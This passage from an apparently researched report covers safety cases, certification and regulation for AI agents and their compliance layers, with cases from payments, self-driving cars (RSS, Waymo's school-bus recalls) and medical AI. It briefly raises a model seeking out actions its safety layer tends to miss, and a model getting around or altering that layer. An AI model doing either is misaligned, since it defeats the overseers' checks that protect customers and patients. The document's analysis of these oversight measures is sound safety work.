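| Every transfer passes through the layer | Only the layer has the payment system's credentials, and the two systems' daily counts match | A new tool that can also move money |
| The layer has the correct payment history | Staff compare a sample of its answers with the ledger | A copy of the ledger that is a day old |
| The layer applies the rule correctly | A proof of the code, and tests at 50.00 and 50.01 dollars | Amounts in another currency |
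| A held payment stays held until the customer confirms | Tests with crashes, time-outs and repeated answers | A second payment that makes the payee no longer "new" |

The last column is the most useful for a reviewer, who should spend most of the time looking for flaws in the argument. The reviewer should also ask whether the main claim is the right one. Because the claim is about a rule, it would still be true if the agent paid the wrong Bob, whom the customer had once paid back for lunch, or if the customer confirmed the payment without reading the name. A claim that customers rarely lose money to the wrong payee would be more valuable but much harder to support.

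Developers usually write their own safety cases, and they may set out to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

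### How much testing is enough

The Nimrod's 30 years of flying were evidence of something, and statistics can show roughly how much such a record is worth. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

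The 3/*n* bound for a clean record holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, or some 8.8 billion miles of driving at the US rate, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

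*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts this arithmetic but questions the assumed fleet of only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the 400 years shrink to 14. Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016, when no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo had reached 271 million driverless miles by September 2026, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). The company adds about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so it has probably passed 275 million by now.

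This doesn't settle the matter, because the 275 million miles must be free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. If that death counts, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles, and any further death would raise it again. The US rate includes deaths regardless of who was at fault, so a fair comparison can't leave out cases like this one just because the Waymo was standing still.

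The software has also changed over those miles, but the calculation assumes that every mile tests the same system. At 50 million miles a quarter, one version would have to run for almost a year and a half to reach 275 million. Waymo can reasonably argue that new versions are mostly improvements on old ones, but this is an engineering argument that needs its own evidence.

Data on more common events accumulate much faster. An independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a gap too large to plausibly be chance. Loupia reports Waymo's own estimate of 841 fewer crashes with injuries over its 271 million miles. These are good reasons to think the cars are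 safer than human drivers overall, but they are weaker evidence about deaths, because a system could avoid many small collisions and still have a rare fault that kills.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars went on sale. This is still true of a new developer's first car, even though Waymo now has a long record, and it is also true of a hospital or bank layer meant to prevent a rare failure. To show that a layer misses fewer than one violation in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 attempted violations with no misses. Ordinary use may take months to produce that many, and made-up violations may not resemble real ones.

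### Certifying only the layer

A language model is too large to verify, and suppliers replace models every few months. A compliance layer can be small and stay the same for years, so one could certify the layer and let a bank use any model behind it. The Simplex architecture already treats complex controllers this way.

The proposal depends on three premises: the layer sees everything, its rules cover every hazard, and its fallback is safe.

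Like Anderson's conditions, the premise that the layer sees everything is realistic for a payment agent with one route to the bank's money, but not for a coding agent with an open shell. The layer also needs the relevant facts, and few companies have records as complete as those Wu and Gong gave Sentinel.

The premise about rules is the weakest. A hospital's compliance layer may have a rule for every drug and still do nothing when the phone agent books a routine appointment for a caller with chest pain, because the booking breaks no rule. An agent can also harm a customer by giving bad advice, which involves no tool call.

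Holding a payment is a safe fallback in most cases, but no single fallback is safe for every medical treatment. Even a good fallback becomes dangerous if the system uses it too often. A car causes little trouble by pulling over once a month but adds a new risk to the road if it does so ten times a day. How often it pulls over depends largely on the driving model, which is not certified.

If the premises hold only approximately, safety again depends on the model. Suppose a layer misses 1% of the dangerous actions that reach it. With a model that proposes 10 dangerous actions per 100,000, one action in a million gets through and does harm. With a model that proposes 1,000 per 100,000, the rate is 100 in a million. The second system does a hundred times as much harm with the same certified layer. The gap would be wider if the second model also looked for actions that the layer tends to miss.

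Certifying the layer alone therefore makes sense for narrow claims, such as "this agent cannot send more than 1,000 dollars a day". That claim depends on only a few numbers, and the model's quality doesn't affect it as long as the model can't get around or alter the layer. Certifying the layer doesn't support the broader claim that the agent is safe. Similarly, air forces still test F-16 pilots even though the plane's automatic recovery system works whoever is flying.

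Lu and Bengio point out that an assessor can examine a model alone, or an agent that already includes its own guardrails, and can then treat that agent as one component of a larger system. This is a practical way to reuse a layer's certificate, provided that the certificate lists the tools and facts the assessor assumed. Whoever assesses the whole system then has to check that those assumptions hold.

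### What the main standards cover

No single standard covers an agent, its layer and the field it works in. The main ones each deal with part of the problem:

| Area | Main standards | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Functional safety | IEC 61508; ISO 26262 for road vehicles | Dangerous faults in electronic systems, such as a failed sensor |
| AI in road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800, used alongside ISO 21448 | Safety of AI components, and hazards that arise even when nothing has broken |
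| Medical software | IEC 62304 and ISO 14971 | How a maker develops and maintains the software, and how it manages risks to patients |
| AI management | ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation governs its AI |

The older standards are a poor fit for language-model agents, because an agent can choose the wrong payee without any part failing. Finance has no close equivalent to the vehicle and medical standards. Supervisors instead expect banks to validate their models.

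### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

New schemes aim to fill the gap for agents. The best known is AIUC-1, which a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC's founder predicts insurance for AI agents will become as common as cyber insurance, and compares AIUC-1 to SOC 2, the auditors' report that many software companies use to show customers that they protect data. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, considers AIUC-1 a strong fit for regulated industries such as healthcare and financial services.

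According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the scheme has more than 50 controls in areas such as safety, security and accountability. It covers risks that SOC 2 does not, including planted instructions and unauthorised actions. An auditor collects evidence once a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. The first auditor was Schellman, which also certifies companies under ISO 42001. Sensiba, another audit firm, says that auditors review an agent's code, configuration and logs, and that the agent then faces thousands of adversarial prompts. This is far more than a review of paperwork, but Sensiba has an interest in the scheme because it sells the audits.

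AIUC writes the rules, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Under ISO 42001, by contrast, an outside accreditation body judges the firms that issue the certificates. Zeltser compares AIUC-1 to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and some ratings were too generous. AIUC's founders reply that they would have to pay the claims if certified agents caused damage. This gives them an incentive to prevent large, insured losses, but a much weaker one to prevent harm that never becomes a claim, such as an agent directing a patient to the wrong clinic.

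The supplier also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a supplier could certify an agent that answers questions about payments and leave out the one that makes them. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

### The EU's high-risk rules

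AIUC-1 is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires a form of product approval for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Their providers must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product or process meets a legal or technical standard.

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by certain EU safety laws and must undergo an outside assessment under them. A system is also generally high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's *Annex III*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. The list includes credit scoring and emergency patient triage, but providers can show that some listed systems pose no significant risk.

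The amendment that postponed the logging duties, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also postponed the other high-risk rules, so guides from early 2026 that give 2 August 2026 are out of date. The dates now depend on the use:

| Use | Who assesses it | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Emergency patient triage (if not a medical device) | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
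| AI in a medical device that needs outside assessment | Usually a notified body, an independent assessor that a government has designated | 2 August 2028 |
| Automated driving | Vehicle approval authorities | Mostly through future changes to vehicle law |
| Fraud detection, or an agent that pays bills | Nobody under these rules | Not on the list |

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires self-assessment, which it calls internal control, for credit scoring and every other use on the list except biometrics. A lender that builds its own scoring system can therefore complete its conformity assessment without an outsider examining the system. The Commission can change this if self-assessment works badly.

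Providers who assess themselves also have few agreed tests to use. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published, is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. But Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and by October 2026 only the quality-management standard was ready.

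The amendment defines a safety component to include any part meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A compliance layer that blocks dangerous doses in a medical device fits that definition. If the layer uses a language model to judge doses, it may itself be a high-risk AI system. A layer made only of hand-written rules probably isn't an AI system under the Act, although an assessor would still examine it as part of the device.

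The amendment's categories for independent assessors place "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies that no other category covers. An assessor that wants to examine agents therefore has to apply for that category. Experience with medical images, for example, falls under a different one.

### When an approved system changes

An assessor examines a system as it is on a particular day, but agents change often. A supplier may update the model, a developer may add a tool, or a bank may rewrite a rule. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. Recital 128 of the Act gives a new operating system, software architecture or intended purpose as examples of changes that can make a system count as new.

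The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after they go on sale, if the provider described the planned changes in the original assessment. It isn't clear that the exception covers an agent whose supplier replaces one finished model with another, since the system has not learned anything by itself. A cautious provider would treat the replacement as a possible substantial modification and test it.

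The amendment also protects older systems. If a provider puts a credit-scoring system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. This protection spares companies from reassessing every old product, but it also gives a lender a reason to keep an outdated model, because a better one could be subject to the full set of duties.

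A pre-agreed change plan can reduce this problem. The developer specifies which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and which results would block it. The assessor approves the plan along with the product, and changes within the plan need no new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts such plans for medical devices.

A plan for the bank's agent might allow a new model version if the layer misses none of 3,000 test violations and wrongly blocks no more than 0.5% of ordinary payments. These tests would compare the old and new models in the same system, so they would not be enough if the bank added a tool that schedules future payments. That tool could move money without going through the layer. The bank would have to show again in its safety case that the layer checks every transfer.

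## Requirements in autonomous driving

A car keeps moving while its compliance layer checks a manoeuvre, and no passenger or remote operator could approve every steering movement. The layer must therefore finish each check before the next command is due and have a replacement manoeuvre ready before it rejects one. It must also rely on assumptions about other drivers, such as whether the one in front is about to brake, because it has no direct access to their intentions. People can choose these assumptions in advance and study the layer's records afterwards.

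### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model of safe driving. They worked at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and wanted an alternative to proving safety by counting miles driven. RSS translates the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others into formulas for five rules. A car should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should be careful where it can't see far, and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

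Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to keep a car from ever causing a crash and to let it make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop the cars beside it from swerving into it.

The rule about the car in front gives a minimum following distance:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

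If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The terms are:

- *v*, the speed of the rear car, which is the one the layer controls
- *w*, the speed of the front car
- ρ, the response time, meaning how long the rear car takes to start braking after the front car does
- *a*, the most that the rear car might accelerate during the response time
- *b*, the least braking that the rear car will apply after the response time
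- *B*, the hardest braking that the front car might apply

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s. During its response time of 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and it then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the front car stops after 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. The rear car accelerates for half a second, covering 10 + 0.375 metres and reaching 21.5 m/s, and then needs another 21.5²/(2 × 4) = 57.8 metres to stop. It covers 68.2 metres in all, so it must start at least 68.2 − 25 = 43.2 metres behind the front car.

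Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. After the two cars' speeds match, the front car is always slower, so the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped.

RSS also specifies what to do when the gap becomes too small. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time, then must brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it must stay stopped while the gap is too small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always follows this rule never hits the car in front. The car starts with a safe gap, every dangerous period begins at the minimum safe gap, and the response ends with either a safe gap or the car at a standstill. The proof holds as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*.

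The rule suits an outside checker because, as in the Simplex architecture, it doesn't depend on how the driving software works. The check also produces an acceleration limit for each nearby car, and the layer applies the strictest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that these limits never contradict each other. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for the one behind and brake for the one in front.

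*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for cars going the same way and for cars that meet head-on in one lane. The head-on distance is the sum of the two stopping distances rather than their difference. With the values above and both cars braking at 4 m/s², it is about 136 metres.

### How much depends on the assumed values

Changing one value at a time changes the 43 metres a great deal:

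| Assumption changed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 63 m |
| Own braking of at least 3 m/s² | 62 m |
| Own braking of at least 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 35 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² at most | 48 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 68 m |

The last row is the most cautious assumption, but it reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. If cars are five metres long, that number falls from about 1,500 an hour with 43-metre gaps to about 980 with 68-metre gaps. Other drivers would also keep moving into the longer gaps, and the car would have to brake each time.

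A less cautious assumption about the front car's braking can lead to a crash. If the layer assumes braking of at most 8 m/s² but the front car brakes at 10 m/s², that car stops five metres earlier than expected. In the worst case, the rear car hits it at about 23 km/h despite following the rule exactly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, since setting them means deciding how much risk is reasonable.

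The main criticism of RSS, made in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), is that its formula needs correct figures for both cars and the road. Uncertainty about these figures makes it hard to guarantee safety without driving too cautiously. A car that has followed every rule can also end up too close to the car ahead when conditions change. If the car in the example reaches ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², the minimum distance rises from 43 to 101 metres, and the car can't add the extra 58 metres at once.

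Defenders of RSS reply that every driver has to make assumptions. According to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020), human drivers do so constantly, and RSS at least states its assumptions as numbers that can differ between driving cultures. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) acknowledges that the rules can sacrifice comfort, progress and fuel efficiency, and describes extensions that would make them less cautious. For example, letting the car swerve as well as brake shortens the gap it needs.

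These replies deal with excessive caution much better than with bad measurements. A proof about following distance doesn't give the layer a way to detect an icy road. Still, engineers can test whether a car can brake at 4 m/s² on a given road, which is a much narrower question than whether it drives safely.

RSS also models only collisions, while traffic law covers more. A car can keep every following distance and still break the law by driving past a school bus that is letting children off.

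### What the new UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards, WP.29, adopted Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185, both on automated driving. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they share a technical foundation. Both cover systems that do all the driving within stated conditions, including those that can ask a human to take over.

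| Requirement | What the maker has to do |
|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manage safety over the system's whole life, and let auditors examine how |
| Safety case | Argue, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, that the system is safe enough |
| Driving standard | Show that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver |
| Traffic rules | Show that the system obeys them |
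| Fallback | Give the system a safe way to respond when it can't continue |
| Reporting | Monitor the vehicles in use and report significant safety events |
| Data recorder | Store safety-relevant data so that authorities can examine it |

The instruments contain fewer pass-or-fail tests than older vehicle rules. According to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the instruments rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. This makes sense for systems that differ so much from one another, but it gives the reviewer of each safety case wide discretion.

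GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance that treats the "competent and careful" standard as a general concept. A maker may compare its system with a model of a good driver or with a description of how a good driver behaves, and the guidance doesn't rank one method above the other. Two makers could therefore meet the same standard with different levels of caution. But the standard's wording prevents a maker from justifying a bad habit by showing that ordinary drivers have it, unless competent and careful drivers have it too.

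The traffic-rule requirement gives a compliance layer an obvious place in the safety case. It is less clear how an authority should verify some of the requirements. In September 2026, the UK pointed out that parts of Regulation 185 set requirements but include no specific provision for assessing them (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

When a car can't continue driving, it has to reach what the rules call a mitigated risk condition. The UK has raised open questions about how to define this condition and what duties remain once the car reaches it. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group warned that one passage on handing control back to a person could be misread as requiring the car to start the handover whenever the user asks, even if the user isn't ready to drive.

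The recorder, officially called a data storage system for automated driving, is the car's counterpart to a bank's audit record. In May 2026, one proposal for the Global Technical Regulation specified images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after an event (listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)), and the drafting body then adopted a revised version. Fourteen seconds of images should be enough to show how a crash happened, but may not show why the car had misjudged the situation a minute earlier.

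Experts are already discussing a second phase of rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan has asked how to deal with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from reading camera images to choosing the movement. Japan is concerned that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's decisions or find the cause of an accident. End-to-end systems are also harder to check from outside, because RSS needs distances and speeds that the model may never output. The safety layer would then have to measure them itself.

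### When the UN rules become binding

UN Regulation 185 can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The vote on 24 June only approved its text. A treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives the countries in the 1958 vehicle agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force when that period ends. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the new framework would enter into force in about a month, which is wrong for Regulation 185.

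Regulation 185 will then apply in every country in the agreement that hasn't objected or opted out. In these countries, which include Japan, South Korea and the EU members, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and the countries recognise one another's approvals.

Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a separate 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It was established by a vote on 24 June, but it doesn't bind carmakers directly. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that each member is expected to start its own process for putting some or all of the text into national law. A member that decides it can't do so must give its reasons in writing.

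### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

The United States has no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against general safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards. States write the traffic laws and decide whether driverless services may operate. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examines how 81 of the agency's existing standards apply to new designs such as automated vehicles. The agency is also revising its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027, and wants to renew its crash-reporting scheme with lighter requirements.

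Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise self-driving vehicles in advance, and a named company is responsible for how each one drives. The Act's safety standard refers to "careful and competent human drivers", which is almost the UN's wording. The government planned to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027, and until then it relies on trials and permits.

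Chinese ministries also decide which vehicles may drive themselves, and have so far admitted selected models to pilot schemes on limited roads. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN drafting group about a national regulation based on the draft Global Technical Regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions. A compliance layer could therefore have to meet more detailed rules in China than those in the UN text.

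Companies can put a new driving system on the road with less prior review in the US than in Britain, so US regulators depend more on what they learn after deployment. Waymo's trouble with school buses is an example.

### Waymo and the school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. The rule is precise enough to write as code. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar earlier incidents were likely (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)).

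Waymo found the cause that month. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software also contained features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. When a car had stopped for a school bus, the software could treat it as blocking the bus and make it drive on. These features already existed, but the problem began with an August 2025 release that changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. That change was enough to make the features override the rule to stop for school buses, even though the rule itself had not changed.

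Waymo installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November, then filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The fix stops the software from prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus, the kind of priority that a rulebook states explicitly.

By then, the Austin school district had counted 19 violations. Five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November saying that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some cars may not yet have received the updates, so these five violations are not strong evidence that the fix failed. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused.

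Later violations are harder to excuse. In early December, Waymo spent four hours testing two cars with seven of the district's buses, but two or three more violations followed, an Austin official told School Transportation News (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By 20 January 2026, Austin's count had reached 24 (Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Atlanta's schools had recorded nine (Education Week (2026)).

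The best-documented case, in Austin on 12 January, had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

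The November fix couldn't have prevented the January failure, because it changed how the software ranks its considerations, and in January the software had a wrong fact. An outside layer with the rule "stay stopped while the stop arm is out" would probably have caught the autumn failures, in which the car was already yielding to the bus. In January it would have helped only if it had read the signals itself, or if a remote answer could not override what the cameras showed. The car was standing still and had time to ask someone, and human approval ought to work best in that situation. The car could also have waited, since blocking traffic for a few minutes is better than driving past children.

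Five other vehicles also passed the bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo moved off. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall. The comparison with human drivers helps in judging whether the cars make roads more dangerous overall, but it would matter little under the UN standard, because a competent and careful driver would stop.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so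 outsiders can't calculate how often the cars fail. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, though a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it.

Waymo has also said that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (Carrier Management, 2026). This claim and the school districts' complaints can both be true, because a system that behaves correctly in 99.9% of 2,000 weekly encounters would still pass two buses illegally each week.

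In two other recalls in 2026, Waymo restricted its service while it worked on a repair. It tightened its weather limits because its cars might drive into floodwater, and restricted motorway driving because they might enter closed construction zones, according to NHTSA. Fleet-wide fallbacks like these don't require the car to detect the danger, so they work even when nobody yet knows why the software fails. Austin's request for no driverless cars during school pick-up and drop-off times would have addressed the school-bus problem in the same way, but would have suspended service for several hours a day.

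## Requirements in medical AI

Medical rules usually depend on the patient, unlike the rule that every car behind a school bus must stop when its stop arm is out. The diabetes drug metformin can be safe for one person and dangerous for another whose kidneys have begun to fail. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists other facts that can change a routine renewal, such as a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant, or a recent pregnancy in someone whose medicine can harm a fetus. A checker needs these facts for each patient, but they may be in another clinic's records, and patients don't always mention them.

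A rule's author also can't list everything a doctor might notice. The American College of Physicians argues that prescription renewal decisions are often more complex than they first appear. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, often finds after six months that a patient's history or situation has changed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

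Refusing a renewal can also do harm. The Utah memo cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. People stop taking medicines for many reasons besides an expired prescription, so easier renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Still, a layer that refused every doubtful request would probably add to the deaths. As a partial fallback, Utah lets pharmacists dispense up to 30 days' supply, or the quantity last dispensed, of many medicines without the prescriber's authorisation.

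### Which software counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted programs that support clinical decisions, provided they meet four criteria:

1. The program does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
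3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the program.

A program that reads a patient's kidney results and recommends a lower dose of metformin can qualify for the exemption if it shows a doctor the results and the guideline. It can't qualify if it gives the recommendation directly to the patient, because the patient is not a health professional. An agent that changes the prescription itself doesn't qualify either, since no professional reviews the change first. The same reasoning probably excludes a compliance layer that blocks an agent's prescriptions without involving a clinician.

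The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. The 2022 version generally treated a program as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of several options. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program otherwise meets the criteria. This is sensible, because adding a worse option doesn't make a doctor's decision safer. However, a doctor may accept a single recommendation with less thought, so it matters more that the program clearly shows the reasons for its recommendation.

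### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither final nor draft guidance. It proposes no policy changes and leaves open whether its ideas fit the agency's legal powers, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA took comments until 19 October. The law firm Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance came several years later.

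The paper ranks risk on a grid with two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. At the lowest level, it gives information, such as a heart disease risk score, without pointing to an action. At the next level it directs someone towards an action, then it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts alone. The second axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

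Advice about hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy therefore ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both are only information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive. Software for patients may also rank higher than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to spot mistakes.

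The grid helps designers of a compliance layer because it applies to each function separately. An agent that renews the allergy drug cetirizine and the blood thinner apixaban acts with the same independence in both cases, but a wrong renewal of apixaban can kill. The layer should require more evidence before allowing an apixaban renewal than for cetirizine.

The FDA suggests testing medical AI with a competency assessment modelled on how doctors train and qualify. It would start with benchmarks in up to ten areas, including clinical knowledge, communication and consistency when questions are rephrased. The safety tests would penalise a system both for missing an emergency and for sending everyone to hospital, much as a compliance checker can fail by missing violations or by blocking acceptable actions. For agents, the tests would also cover whether the system recognises a tool error and stops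 for a person before taking an irreversible step.

An exam is weaker evidence about a model than about a person, so the FDA's plan also includes clinical confirmation. The options range from testing on past patient records to running a prospective trial. One option is shadow deployment, in which the system receives real cases but the people treating the patient do not see its answers. Testers can then compare its answers with decisions it could not have influenced. Under every option, they would evaluate the finished product, not the language model alone.

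The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, strongly favours this, partly because a study before launch covers only one version of the software. But monitoring can find some harms only after patients have suffered them, and a patient who has a bad reaction may go to a hospital that never reports it to the maker. Accepting more uncertainty in return for monitoring is reasonable for hydrocortisone advice but much less so for stroke treatment.

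The paper proposes no separate rules for agents. As Covington points out, it also doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices, or how much evidence each part of the grid requires. A phone agent that only books appointments may not be a device, while one that advises callers on their symptoms may be. A company that adds symptom advice to its booking agent could therefore need FDA approval for a product that didn't need it before.

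The FDA has cleared at least one product with a language model, UpDoc, which received clearance in December 2025. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician. This design is close to a compliance layer because the model can converse freely but is not authorized to make decisions.

### Planning changes in advance

The FDA calls its version of a pre-agreed change plan a predetermined change control plan. Covington dates the first ones to 2020, and Congress gave them a legal basis in 2022. A plan must include the intended changes, the tests for them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

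Suppose a company sells software that looks for cancer in breast X-rays from two brands of scanner. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software for a third brand. The protocol would specify how many images the test needs, who labels them, and how many cancers the new version must find without raising more false alarms. If the new version fails the test, the company keeps the old one. The plan wouldn't allow the company to extend the software to ultrasound images, because that would change what the device is for.

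These plans are harder to use for a device built on a supplier's language model, because if the supplier changed the model without notice, nobody would run the tests. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how makers should detect such changes. Innolitics suggests requiring notice by contract and running the same tests every night, which would reveal a change if it affects the test cases.

### The EU's device rules

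The EU has no exemption like the one defined by the four US criteria. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a device in class IIa or higher, even if a doctor reviews the information. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent notified body must assess devices in all these classes. From August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk duties will also apply to those that use AI.

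A prescription agent would probably face such an assessment before treating its first patient in the EU. Each country would also have to allow software to prescribe, since national law decides who may do so.

### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

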